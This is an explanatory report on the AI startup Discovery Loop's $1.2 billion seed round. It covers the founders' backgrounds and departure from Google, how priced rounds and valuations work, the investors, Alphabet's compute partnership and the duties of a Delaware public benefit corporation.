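# Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion seed round and its plan to automate research

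## The company, its founders and how a first funding round works

Discovery Loop is an artificial intelligence company in Palo Alto, California, that aims to automate scientific and engineering research. On 2 December 2026, when it was about four months old, it announced a seed round of $1.2 billion. A seed round is a company's first substantial sale of shares, or of rights to shares, to outside investors. The venture capital firms Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round. Discovery Loop's chief executive, Jeff Dean, had been Google's chief scientist until August, and the three other founders, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, had also held senior posts there. Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that the money is for assembling a team and building systems that help researchers and engineers solve harder problems.

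Discovery Loop plans to build those systems largely from agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as code editors, with little human direction. It wants the agents to propose experiments, run them, study the results and choose what to try next, starting with experiments in machine learning. Repeating this thousands of times takes a lot of compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

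### The founders

Dean, who is 58, earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Washington in 1996 and joined Google in 1999. According to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend to leave*, Google then had 20 people, working above what is now a T-Mobile store. Dean and Ghemawat had both worked earlier at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, and they have written much of their best-known software together.

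At Google they worked on a problem caused by the size of the web. An index of billions of pages does not fit on one computer, and when a job runs on thousands of computers, some of them will fail before it ends. MapReduce, which Dean and Ghemawat published in 2004, let programmers ignore most of this by writing just two functions. To count how often each word occurs on the web, the "map" function goes through a page and outputs every word with the number 1 beside it. The software then gathers all the entries for each word in one place, and the "reduce" function adds them up. MapReduce divides the pages among the machines, moves the data and repeats the work of any machine that fails. Bigtable, a storage system, kept web pages and other data in very large tables spread across many machines. Spanner, a later database, keeps its records consistent across data centres on different continents.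 In 2012 Dean and Ghemawat shared the ACM Prize in Computing, which the Association for Computing Machinery gives for early and mid-career work, for their leadership in systems of this kind.

Dean's second career, in neural networks, began in 2011, when he joined Google X, the company's laboratory for speculative projects. He helped found Google Brain, the research team that made deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) a central activity at Google. GeekWire also calls Le a co-founder of Brain, though most accounts credit Andrew Ng, Greg Corrado and Dean.

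Le and Vinyals are best known for research on language. In 2014, they introduced the sequence-to-sequence model with Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI. One network reads a sentence and turns it into a list of numbers, and a second network uses those numbers to write a new sentence word by word. They tested the model on translation from English to French, but the method works for other tasks that turn one string of text into another, which is also what a chatbot does. Vinyals and Dean also worked with Geoffrey Hinton, now one of Discovery Loop's investors, on distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a large one so that it can do much of the same work with less computing power. Le contributed to chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Vinyals went on to co-lead Gemini, Google's main family of AI models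 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*).

On its website, Discovery Loop lists many more things that the founders "pioneered" or led the creation of, without specifying who did what. The list includes AlphaFold, the protein-structure system for which Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who are not among the founders, shared a Nobel prize. The company also says there that three of its founders are among the AI researchers whose work is cited most often, and that two have a similar standing in distributed systems. There are four founders, so at least one of them, presumably Dean, is in both groups.

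Still, the overlap is a large part of the company's pitch. Running thousands of experiments at once takes machine-learning research to decide what to try, but it also involves scheduling, storage and broken machines, which Dean and Ghemawat spent the 2000s working on. Dean made this argument when he launched the company, in a thread that Jordan Jacobs of Radical Ventures reprinted in *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*. Jacobs, who is a lead investor and so hardly disinterested, adds that this is "perhaps the most pedigreed AI founding team ever". According to the thread, the four have worked together for 14 to 30 years.

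Dean had also backed 37 AI start-ups with his own money over about two years, often before their first large rounds, according to Fortune's *Jeff Dean, Google’s chief scientist, is quietly betting on the next wave* (2025). All this helps to explain why investors would commit this much money before the company had a product on sale, but it is not evidence that automated research will work.

### The departure from Google

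The four founders' departure became public on Wednesday 5 August 2026, during a larger upheaval. At the end of the working day in London, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told employees that Hassabis would give up that title and become chairman. Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging Brain with DeepMind, the London company that Hassabis had co-founded. The news about Dean and his colleagues broke minutes later, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026).

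Hassabis also became chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs, its drug-discovery business. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, took over running the laboratory. His new title was senior vice-president, reporting to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. The post includes responsibility for developing Gemini, according to Fortune (2026), but not the title of chief executive. Alphabet's shares fell by 4% or 5% on the day's news, depending on the report. Because the announcements came almost together, it is impossible to tell how much of the fall was due to the news about Dean.

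A Google spokesperson said the two events were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. The same report describes a laboratory under strain, with Gemini 3.5 Pro months late and several employees saying publicly that they had resigned over a contract with the Pentagon. In June, Jumper had left for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, another co-lead of Gemini, had left for OpenAI.

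*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites estimates from the data firm Zeki that Google DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two for each departure in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki uses public information and excludes managers and executives, so the figures are only loosely relevant to people of Dean's rank. Current and former staff told Nolan that the causes were low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, cash offers from rivals and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic.

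Dean gave a different explanation. He told *The New York Times* that a company outside Google might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, and he told *Wired* that the idea had come together only in recent weeks. GeekWire reports that at a graduation ceremony in June, he had already named tools that speed up scientific discovery among the problems worth solving. The timing is consistent with both his interest in the idea and the laboratory's troubles, and the public record does not show how much each contributed to his departure. The parting was friendly. Pichai wished Dean well in a memo to staff, and Google became both an investor in the new company and its supplier of computing power.

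### The company in December 2026

Discovery Loop, Inc. launched as a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised on the launch. This is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns. At launch, the company had no office and few staff beyond the founders. Dean said in his launch thread that the first tasks were to find an office and hire people.

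By 2 December the company had 43 people, including the four founders. Dean writes that thousands of people applied within 24 hours of the launch, and that the company held more than 400 interviews in person, mostly over coffee, before it had an office. That is at least ten interviews for each of the 39 people hired, although some candidates may have had several. The team includes people who had founded their own companies and medallists from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils.

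It also includes three of the 20 people who have won the ACM Prize in Computing. Two of them are Dean and Ghemawat, and Dean did not name the third in his announcement.

The round comes to about $28 million for each member of the company's small staff. Even if each person cost $1 million a year, spending the whole round on pay would take nearly 28 years. Leading AI researchers can cost several times that, and the company is still hiring, but the sum makes most sense as a budget for compute. Discovery Loop has published no breakdown, but Dean writes that its experiments already run on a scale "on par with much larger organizations", which would be expensive if true.

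### How a priced funding round works

Seed rounds usually raise a few million dollars at most, enough for a handful of people to build a first product. After reports of a $2 billion seed round appeared in 2025, Garfinkle (2025) asked in *The oxymoron of Mira Murati’s reported $2 billion seed round* whether a round that large could be a seed. It can, because "seed" ordinarily refers to the stage before the later rounds that investors call Series A, Series B and so on, and sets no limit on the sum.

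The founders first present their plans to venture capital firms, which invest other people's money in young companies in return for shares. One firm, or sometimes two, leads the round by negotiating the terms and usually puts in a large part of the money. The other investors either accept those terms or stay out. Discovery Loop had chosen its two lead investors by the time it launched in August. The round closed later, once the remaining investors had committed.

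The main term is the price, and a small invented company is enough to show how it works. Its founders own all 8 million of its shares. They and the lead investor agree that the company is worth $8 million as it stands. This is the pre-money valuation, and it makes each share worth $1. The company then creates 2 million new shares and sells them for $2 million. It now has 10 million shares and $2 million more in the bank, and its post-money valuation is the pre-money figure plus the sum raised, or $10 million. The investors' part of the company follows from a single division:

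investors' share = sum raised ÷ post-money valuation = $2 million ÷ $10 million = 20%

The founders hold as many shares as before, but these now make up 80% of the company instead of all of it, a reduction called dilution. On paper they have lost nothing, since 80% of $10 million is the same $8 million they started with. But they have given up a fifth of whatever the company later earns or is worth, and often some control. If investors in the next round also buy a fifth of the company, the founders' share falls to 80% of 80%, or 64%.

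It matters whether a reported valuation is pre-money or post-money. A newspaper might write only that our company raised $2 million "at a valuation of $10 million". The investors bought 20% of the company if that figure is post-money, but under 17% ($2 million out of $12 million) if it is pre-money.

A valuation is the price per share that a few buyers paid for new shares, multiplied by the total number of shares, rather than an appraisal of the whole business. The new shares are often better than the old ones. Venture investors commonly receive preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before the founders get anything. If our company did badly and sold for $3 million, the investors would recover their $2 million first, and the founders, with 80% of the shares, would divide the remaining $1 million.

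Dean calls the Discovery Loop round "oversubscribed", meaning that investors offered more money than the company had set out to raise. If investors offered our company $3 million instead of $2 million, it could turn the extra million away. It could also sell 3 million shares at $1, leaving the founders with about 73%. Or it could raise the price to $1.50 and sell the original 2 million shares for $3 million, leaving the founders with 80% of a company with a post-money valuation of $15 million. A company chooses its own target, and Dean gives neither Discovery Loop's target nor the amount investors offered.

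Some seed rounds set no share price. Investors pay immediately for a right to receive shares later, and the number of shares depends on the valuation set in a later round. Discovery Loop has not said whether its investors bought shares or such rights. As Stanciuc points out, it has not disclosed a valuation either, though press reports in August mentioned one of around $10 billion. Without a confirmed valuation, nobody outside the company can work out how much of it the $1.2 billion bought.

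## The $1.2 billion round: investors, timing and valuation

### From the pitch to the closing

Discovery Loop's founders were raising money before their departure from Google became public. In the week of the launch, Jacobs wrote that they had presented their slides to Radical Ventures "just a few weeks back", which puts the meeting around July. In the thread that Jacobs reprinted, Dean wrote that the four had shown their pitch to "a handful" of venture capital firms and were "delighted to have selected" Radical and Khosla Ventures to lead. Unlike most start-ups, they could choose their investors, which must have helped them negotiate the price.

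On 5 August the company named the two leads and four other backers (Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Alphabet) but did not say how much they were investing. Hemmadi (2026), in *Radical Ventures backs Google superstars’ new AI science startup*, reported "a round of undisclosed size". Wilson Sonsini described the round as still in progress, with the two firms leading it, and Dean expected to close it "over the next few weeks".

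The news that the round had closed came 17 weeks later, on 2 December. The delay doesn't necessarily mean that anything went wrong. Neither Dean nor Reuters (2026) gave a closing date, so the money may have arrived well before the announcement. In mid-November, the forecasting company FutureSearch called the seed round "already-completed", without giving a date. A large round can also close in stages, with the lead investors paying first and others joining over the following months. Collecting signatures from more than 200 individuals takes time too.

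The same six firms appear in the August and December announcements, and Dean named no other institutions. The December announcement added the amount, the participation of the individual investors and the word "oversubscribed".

### The two reported valuations

Business Insider reported in August that Discovery Loop was in talks to raise about $1 billion at a valuation of around $10 billion, according to Stanciuc. The headline called Dean a former Google executive, so the story appeared after the launch, when the company had already chosen its lead investors. The company eventually raised $1.2 billion, about 20% more than the reported figure. The difference would make sense if the talks were about the seed round and the company enlarged it to add investors.

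Nobody has confirmed the $10 billion valuation. FutureSearch notes that the figure also appears in some databases of private companies, but calls it a rumour. Such databases often take their figures from press reports, so these entries may come from the same claim.

In September, the Chinese business outlet Jiemian (界面) relayed a report that the company was seeking funding at a valuation of about $50 billion, five times the August figure (*AI初创公司Discovery Loop据报寻求融资，估值目标500亿美元*, 2026). Jiemian added that the terms could still change and that the company might not get that valuation.

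Most of the evidence suggests that the $50 billion valuation referred to a later round, not the seed round. Jiemian wrote of a "new round" and separately mentioned the $10 billion talks from the previous month. FutureSearch also treated the $50 billion as an asking price for a future deal. The size of the seed round supports this reading too. At a $50 billion valuation, two lead investors, four other firms and more than 200 people would have shared less than 2.5% of the company for their $1.2 billion, which is very little for investors taking the risk of a first round.

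This does not settle it, because Jiemian was passing on somebody else's reporting and the Chinese phrase for a "new round" can also mean that a company is raising money. In September Discovery Loop had not yet announced that its seed round was closed. A company with more offers than it needs can raise the price of a round that is still open, or charge different investors different prices, so some of the $1.2 billion may have come in at more than the August price. As of early December, no announced deal has met the reported $50 billion target, and the price of the seed round is unknown.

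The valuation may eventually become public. According to FutureSearch, some databases describe the seed investment as convertible preferred stock, which holders can exchange for ordinary shares. If the databases are right, the investors bought actual shares at an agreed price rather than rights to future shares. A Delaware company must describe any preferred shares in its charter, which is public and normally includes the original price per share. Anyone with that price and a good estimate of the number of shares could work out the valuation.

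FutureSearch forecast the valuation Discovery Loop would set in its first priced round led by an investor other than Alphabet, if the company announced one by the end of 2027. Its median was $25 billion, with a one-in-four chance of $50 billion or more and a roughly one-in-five chance that no such round would come to light. The seed round would count if a credible news outlet reported its price. The forecast is therefore not an estimate of the seed valuation, because it mixes that past sale, at perhaps $10 billion, with a future one at perhaps several times that. FutureSearch also cautions that asking prices tend to shrink before a deal closes. Thinking Machines Lab, another AI start-up with well-known founders, had aimed for $50 billion and ended up at about $45 billion.

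### What $1.2 billion buys

The price is unknown, but for each reported valuation, the share of the company the investors would own is the $1.2 billion raised divided by the post-money valuation.

| If the valuation was | Post-money valuation | Investors' share |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, pre-money | $11.2 billion | 10.7% |
| $10 billion, post-money | $10 billion | 12% |
| $50 billion, pre-money | $51.2 billion | 2.3% |
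| $50 billion, post-money | $50 billion | 2.4% |

The founders and staff would have given up about 11% to 12% of the company at a $10 billion valuation, and about 2.4% at $50 billion.

A comparable deal from January suggests that the first row of the table is the more usual case. The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI* (2026) reports that Humans&, a three-month-old start-up whose founders came from Anthropic, xAI and other laboratories, raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion. That valuation looks like $4 billion plus the new money. If so, the investors bought 10.7% of Humans&, the same share as in the first row. This shows only that investors in this kind of company normally buy about a tenth of it, and it isn't evidence of what Discovery Loop's investors paid.

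Suppose the August and September reports were both right and referred to different rounds. If the seed investors bought 12% of the company at a $10 billion valuation, and new investors then valued it at $50 billion before adding their own money, the seed investors' $1.2 billion stake would be worth $6 billion on paper within months. The prospect of such a gain could draw investors into a seed round, whether or not the second deal happened.

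The figure of $28 million per employee has a precedent. The Star reported that Ricursive, a start-up that uses AI to design chips, had raised $335 million by January with fewer than ten employees, which is at least $37 million per employee.

Discovery Loop has not published what it pays for computing. Assuming a price of $3 an hour for each high-end AI chip, $1.2 billion would rent 400 million chip-hours, enough to keep 10,000 chips running day and night for about four and a half years, at $263 million a year. At $6 an hour, the money would last half as long. If the company also spent $1 million a year on each of 43 employees, the money would still last nearly four years at the lower chip price.

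But the company is unlikely to stay that size. With 200 employees and 30,000 chips at $3 an hour, it would spend almost $1 billion a year and use up the seed money in about 15 months. Growth like this would explain why a company might discuss its next round before announcing its first. However, Dominguez (2026) reports in *Google just funded the startup its 4 best people left to build* that Alphabet is supplying the computing for at least the first year. Without knowing the terms, outsiders can't tell how fast the company is spending the seed money.

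### The firms behind the round

Radical Ventures, a Toronto firm that specialises in AI, has publicly explained why it invested. Its short profile, *Discovery Loop*, calls the founders "legends" and describes their plan to run thousands of experiments at the same time, first in the company's own machine-learning research and later in engineering, medicine, materials and clean energy. The profile mentions no customers, products or revenue forecast. It is marketing, and Radical's partners presumably had more to go on when they decided to invest, but their public case is about the founders and their method.

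The deal also fits with Radical's other investments. Radical and Lightspeed had both already backed Ricursive, and Jacobs lists Crusoe, which builds data centres, among Radical's holdings. If automated research works and spreads, it will need a lot of data centres, so Radical could gain from its stakes in both Discovery Loop and Crusoe.

Khosla Ventures made a similar bet in 2019, when it put $50 million into OpenAI. Much like Discovery Loop today, OpenAI then had well-known researchers, large computing bills and no commercial product. The investment has paid off many times over, but the firm invested at a valuation far below Discovery Loop's $10 billion, and one success is weak evidence of how often such bets succeed.

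The other firms have connections to Google or its rivals. John Doerr, the investor behind Doerr Capital, led Kleiner Perkins' investment in Google in 1999, the year Dean joined the company, and became a Google board member. Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion round for Anthropic in 2025. Khosla and Lightspeed will do well if OpenAI and Anthropic keep their lead, so they can invest in Discovery Loop without believing it will beat the larger laboratories. Their shares are partly insurance in case a small company finds a faster way of doing research.

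### The 200 individuals

Dean named seven of the individual investors:

- Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel prize in physics for work on neural networks, and has since become known for warnings about AI.
- Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and has a billion-dollar start-up of his own, AMI Labs.
- Jennifer Doudna shared the 2020 Nobel prize in chemistry for the gene-editing method CRISPR.
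- John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University, helped develop the simplified processor designs that most phones now use.
- Fei-Fei Li led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures on which deep learning had its breakthrough in 2012.
- Raquel Urtasun founded Waabi, a Toronto company that develops self-driving lorries.
- Vint Cerf co-designed the protocols that connect the networks of the internet.

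All seven are distinguished, but all except Doudna have obvious ties to the founders, to Google or to the lead investors, so their support does not amount to seven independent endorsements of the company's plan. Hinton worked at Google for ten years, much of that time in Dean's organisation. Cerf joined Google in 2005, and Hennessy became chair of Alphabet's board in 2018. Li is a scientific partner at Radical, and Dean had personally invested in her company, World Labs. Khosla Ventures led Waabi's first large funding round in 2021, in which Radical, Hinton and Li also invested. Vinyals has joined LeCun's new venture fund, according to Stanciuc.

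It is proper for people who have worked with the founders for years to invest in the round. They know things about the founders that no pitch could convey, so their willingness to invest is some evidence in the company's favor. But they also have motives that an outside investor would lack, such as friendship and a wish to stay close to interesting work.

The individual investors probably supplied only a small part of the money. Dean did not say how the $1.2 billion was divided between firms and individuals. If 200 people each invested $1 million, which would be a lot for most academics, they would account for a sixth of the round. At $250,000 each, they would account for about 4%. A scientist who put in $250,000 at a post-money valuation of $10 billion would own 0.0025% of the company. The investors' names are worth more to Discovery Loop than their cash, since they can help it recruit staff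 and find laboratories willing to try its systems.

### What the pitch slides showed

Dean published some of the pitch slides, and Dominguez describes several of them. One, titled "Strong Expertise in AI and Systems", shows the rankings behind the company's citation claims. The rankings come from Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and confirm that Dean is the founder who appears in both groups. Another slide states the company's mission and connects it to the Grand Challenges, a list of 14 hard problems from the US National Academy of Engineering.

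Dominguez is most interested in the slide about management. Google Brain had about 600 people at its peak under Dean, and his research and AI teams later grew to about 4,400. The slide also lists people from the founders' teams who went on to start companies, including founders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Thinking Machines, Mistral and Safe Superintelligence. Dominguez thinks the real pitch is that the founders trained the people who now run the AI industry.

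The citation rankings in the slides are accurate, but Google Scholar groups researchers by subject labels they choose themselves, and citations reflect work that other people found useful years ago. The rankings show that the founders have had important ideas, but not that they can run a business. The management figures are more relevant, because a company that tries many research directions at once will need people who have organised large research groups.

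The list of alumni is harder to interpret, because an organisation with thousands of talented people in a fast-growing field will produce many founders even if its managers are mediocre, and the slide included no comparison with other laboratories. An investor might also see the departures as a sign that the organisation had trouble keeping talented people.

The posted slides are weak evidence of what else the pitch contained. Dean described them as a few slides about the founders' background, and the company would have had good reasons not to post a budget, product plan or revenue forecast if the pitch included one.

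### Paying for reputations

HedgeCo.Net's *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), a comment for professional investors, makes the sceptical case most directly. It argues that investors priced a three-month-old company on "the pedigree of its founders rather than revenue", and that its commercial plans "remain undefined". Like other outsiders, HedgeCo.Net does not know the price, but its description is hard to dispute. Dean has announced no product and has said only that a small group of companies is seeing early results. FutureSearch also lowered its forecast because the company had nothing visible to show.

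The high cost of AI research is a common explanation for the round, and it explains the size well but not the valuation. The Star reports that, because of the cost of computing, "hundreds of millions of dollars are increasingly the table stakes" for investors who want to back a new idea, even as many financial analysts and people in the industry warn of a bubble. But a company that needs $1.2 billion for chips could sell 12% of itself to get the money, or 60%, depending on what investors think the rest of the business is worth. In August the rest of the business was four founders and a plan, so a $10 billion valuation would come to $2.5 billion per founder.

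So the investors' case has to rest on the founders and on how few people share their combination of skills. Dean chose his own investments in much the same way. According to Fortune, he consistently backed start-ups whose founding teams were deeply technical and often had academic backgrounds. His reputation has also helped the company fill its first 39 posts while much larger laboratories were competing for the same researchers.

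The weakness in this case is that the founders did their best-known work inside Google. Google gave them data centres, an enormous stream of data, experienced colleagues and products with more than a billion users, and it paid for the projects that failed. Their record is excellent evidence that they can build things under those conditions, but weaker evidence about a company that has to find its own customers. Dean reports that within several days of the launch, the team had organised its system around its own infrastructure, including a file system and software for scheduling jobs across many machines. This suggests that their engineering skill has survived the move, though that skill was not in doubt.

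How much of this matters depends on the price. Suppose, for simplicity, that Discovery Loop either becomes a $100 billion company or ends up worth nothing, and that later funding rounds halve the seed investors' share. If they bought 12% at a $10 billion valuation, they would end up with 6%, worth $6 billion if the company succeeded. That is five times what they paid, so they would break even on average if the chance of success were one in five. If they bought 2.4% at a $50 billion valuation, they would end up with 1.2%, worth $1.2 billion. They would then break even only if success were certain, and to expect a profit they would have to believe the company could be worth several hundred billion dollars. The round could reasonably be considered a good bet at the first price and a terrible one at the second. Outsiders who don't know the price can say that the investors took a large risk on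 four people's reputations, but not that they overpaid.

The example leaves out a middle outcome, in which a larger company buys Discovery Loop mainly to employ its staff. FutureSearch counts this among the main risks to a further funding round, but the staff's reputations could attract a buyer even if the original plan fails, allowing the seed investors to recover money. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who had left to found the chatbot company Character.AI, and Character.AI's investors made a profit. If Discovery Loop's investors hold preferred shares on the usual terms, a sale for $2 billion would return their whole $1.2 billion before the founders received anything, even though the investors might own only 12% of the company.

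That protection depends on the team's willingness to stay. Dominguez points out that California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining or starting a competitor, which is one reason the founders could leave Google and set up a rival research company. The same law would let Discovery Loop's researchers leave. Start-ups usually deal with this by making founders and employees earn their shares over about four years, so anyone who leaves early gives up some of them. But a rival that badly wants someone can offer to compensate them for the lost shares.

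The risk is also concentrated for the two lead firms. Seed investors traditionally put small sums into many companies because they expect most of them to fail and a few to pay for the rest. HedgeCo.Net warns that a seed round this large leaves the leads far more exposed than normal to a single result. Neither firm has disclosed its share, but if one of them put $300 million from a $1 billion fund into Discovery Loop, 30% of that fund would depend on one company, and the fund would need that company to succeed in order to do well.

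## Alphabet's role and the duties of a public benefit corporation

Alphabet, through Google, is the only investor in the round known to be a supplier to Discovery Loop. It is also a possible competitor.

### What Google has agreed to

*The next chapter of our AI momentum* reproduces the messages that Pichai and Hassabis sent to Google DeepMind's staff on 5 August. Pichai called Google a "founding investor and Cloud partner" of the new company and said the two would collaborate on "a research framework for ML [machine learning] systems and related infrastructure advances". He did not explain the phrase, which could mean shared software or an agreement about joint research. Either way, it covers the field in which Discovery Loop is starting.

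GeekWire reports that Google will supply computing power for at least the first year, which would end around August 2027. Wilson Sonsini describes a "long-term partnership" for cloud and compute. A contract with a fixed first year and an option to extend would fit both descriptions.

Alphabet has not said how much it invested or what share of the company it received. An investment of $200 million would have bought 2% at a post-money valuation of $10 billion, or 0.4% at $50 billion. Neither company has said whether Alphabet paid entirely in cash or has a seat on Discovery Loop's board. Cloud companies sometimes pay for part of a stake with computing credits, as Microsoft reportedly did with OpenAI. A start-up can spend such credits only with the investor, so they are worth less to it than cash.

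The price of the computing is also private, and it could matter as much as the size of the stake. For example, a one-third discount on 10,000 chips rented around the clock at $3 an hour each would save Discovery Loop about $88 million a year. Whether the company must buy a minimum amount or may use other suppliers is not public either. Dean writes that the company's own software gives it control over "when and where our experiments run", which should make it easier to change supplier. But if that software is tuned to Google's AI chips (TPUs), switching will take more work.

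Neither company has published any terms on intellectual property or on Google's rights to the research. Those terms could be the most valuable part of the deal. The founders were still at Google when they presented their plans to investors. California protects employees' rights to inventions they make in their own time with their own equipment, but not if the invention relates to the employer's business or planned research, as automating machine-learning research plainly does at Google. An idea for a company is not an invention, so Google may never have had a claim. Still, a venture firm investing a large sum would want Google's written promise not to claim any rights, and Google could have asked for shares or research rights in return. Nobody has reported such a promise, and this is only a guess.

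### A stake in lost work, or money for a rival

*Four Top Google Scientists Are Leaving to Start Their Own AI Company* (Small, 2026) reports that Pichai tried to persuade the founders to stay at Google before he gave his blessing. The Chinese business outlet Yicai published a similar account, *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业* (刘, 2026), in which Pichai reportedly met them several times and Google invested after they had decided to leave. By then Google probably couldn't have stopped the company, because the founders had their pick of venture firms, but by investing it could own part of what they built next.

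This makes the investment sensible, but Google may not have kept much of the founders' work. Suppose Alphabet bought 2%, later rounds halved its share, and Discovery Loop became a $100 billion company. The stake would be worth $1 billion, which is little for a company worth several trillion. A method that made Gemini noticeably cheaper to train could be worth far more, if Google had the right to use it. So whether Google has kept a share in the founders' work depends mostly on the research terms, which are private.

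The less flattering interpretation is that Google is funding a competitor while its own laboratory loses staff. A Google spokesperson acknowledged to Nolan that the company needed to improve at coding and agents, both of which Discovery Loop's plan depends on. A Google engineer also described large retention bonuses for some staff. Researchers thinking of leaving can now see that Google may invest in their start-up.

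Discovery Loop competes with Google for researchers but not yet for customers, since it intends to be its own first customer. Most of the damage to Google came from the resignations. Alphabet's investment added little to that damage, because the round was oversubscribed and would probably have filled without it.

The computing power is a more serious contribution, because Google's own researchers can't use the chips it reserves for Discovery Loop. At a Stanford event just after leaving Google, Dean was asked what he could do outside the company that he couldn't do inside it. 刘 reports that he first mentioned focus, then said that a small, well-funded team can now rent computing on a scale that only companies like Google used to have. Google's cloud business therefore helped make it practical for the founders to leave.

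### The larger deal with Anthropic

Google has a much bigger arrangement of the same kind with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In April 2026, Google agreed to invest $10 billion in cash at a $350 billion valuation, and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, based on contracts Anthropic filed before its planned stock-market listing. The April deal also included 5 gigawatts of computing capacity (Axios, *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet*, 2026), roughly the electrical output of five large nuclear reactors.

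*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it. That is three times the maximum Google would invest under the April deal. After the listing, Google would own 13.7% of Anthropic, in shares that generally carry no votes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Google therefore has a large financial interest in Anthropic, which is both a rival and an enormous customer, but little formal control over it.

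Discovery Loop's terms may differ considerably from Anthropic's. Anthropic has a second investor and supplier in Amazon, which helps it bargain, whereas Discovery Loop has named only Google. Outsiders know Anthropic's terms because companies that want to sell shares to the public must disclose their important contracts, a requirement that doesn't apply to private companies.

### When the money comes back as revenue

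Deals like these have led to complaints about circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer and the customer uses the money to buy from the supplier. Suppose a cloud company pays $300 million for 3% of a start-up. Over the next year the start-up spends $240 million of that money on the investor's cloud service, which costs the investor $160 million to provide.

The cloud company now reports an extra $240 million in revenue and $80 million in profit, although no money has come from outside the two companies. Its $300 million investment does not count as an expense because it bought an asset. If other investors later pay a higher price for the start-up's shares, the cloud company can also report a gain on its stake.

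Shareholders may mistake such revenue for independent demand, value the cloud company more highly, and encourage it to build more data centres and make more investments of the same kind. If the start-up fails, the cloud company loses both its investment and its customer, and may be left with data centres that nobody needs. Something similar happened around 2000, when telephone equipment makers such as Lucent had lent customers billions to buy their products and many of those customers went bankrupt.

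Defenders usually reply that the start-up needs the computing whoever provides it, and that the investor gets real shares for its money. In the example, the cloud company has spent $220 million (the $300 million, less $240 million in revenue, plus $160 million in costs) and owns 3% of a business. If that business later earns money from its own customers, it can pay for computing with that money instead of the investor's, and the early investment looks like ordinary help for a buyer short of cash.

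This reply works better for Anthropic than for Discovery Loop. Anthropic (2026) reported sales running at more than $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so outside customers were already paying for much of its computing. Discovery Loop has no known revenue, and investors will pay its whole cloud bill for now.

But Discovery Loop's spending on Google's cloud is circular only up to the amount Alphabet invested. If Alphabet invested $100 million and Discovery Loop spent $600 million on Google's cloud, at least $500 million of that would come from the other investors, so Google would receive more than Alphabet put in. The sums are also small for Google. If Discovery Loop spent all $1.2 billion on Google's cloud, that would be about 1% of what Anthropic has promised to pay.

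### What Delaware law requires

The Delaware General Assembly created the public benefit corporation in 2013. These companies pay tax, can distribute profits and can list on a stock exchange. The additional rules that apply to them are in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*.

The company's charter must name at least one specific public benefit, and the charter's wording is what counts in law, whatever the company says elsewhere about its mission. A public benefit is defined broadly as a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative one, on people or interests other than the shareholders as such. Scientific and technological effects count, so faster research would easily qualify. Jacobs and Dean stated the mission in their launch thread as to "automate machine learning, science, and engineering to accelerate discoveries and progress". If the charter uses similar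 words, almost anything the company does would serve the benefit. A charter promise to publish a certain share of its results would bind the directors much more tightly.

The directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. Suppose Discovery Loop's system finds a cheap new battery material, and a manufacturer offers $500 million for exclusive rights. Publishing the recipe would let every battery maker use it but would earn the company nothing. The directors may publish it, or take the $500 million and argue that it will pay for more discoveries. Either decision is lawful if they inform themselves, have no personal interest in the outcome and avoid a choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a test few decisions would fail.

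The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The report must state the board's objectives, the standards the board has chosen for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require it. If the period began at the August launch, the first report is due by August 2028.

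Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At a valuation of $10 billion, a 2% stake is worth $200 million. If each of the 200 or so individual investors put in $250,000, together they would own about 0.5%, too little to sue. At a valuation of $50 billion, all the seed investors together would own about 2.4%, so most of them would have to join a lawsuit. If the company listed its shares, shareholders with $2 million of stock could sue.

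A patient waiting for a medicine, or a university that wants access to the system, has no such right, because the directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Directors without a conflict of interest are also unlikely to pay damages for getting the balance wrong, since the law does not treat this as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says so.

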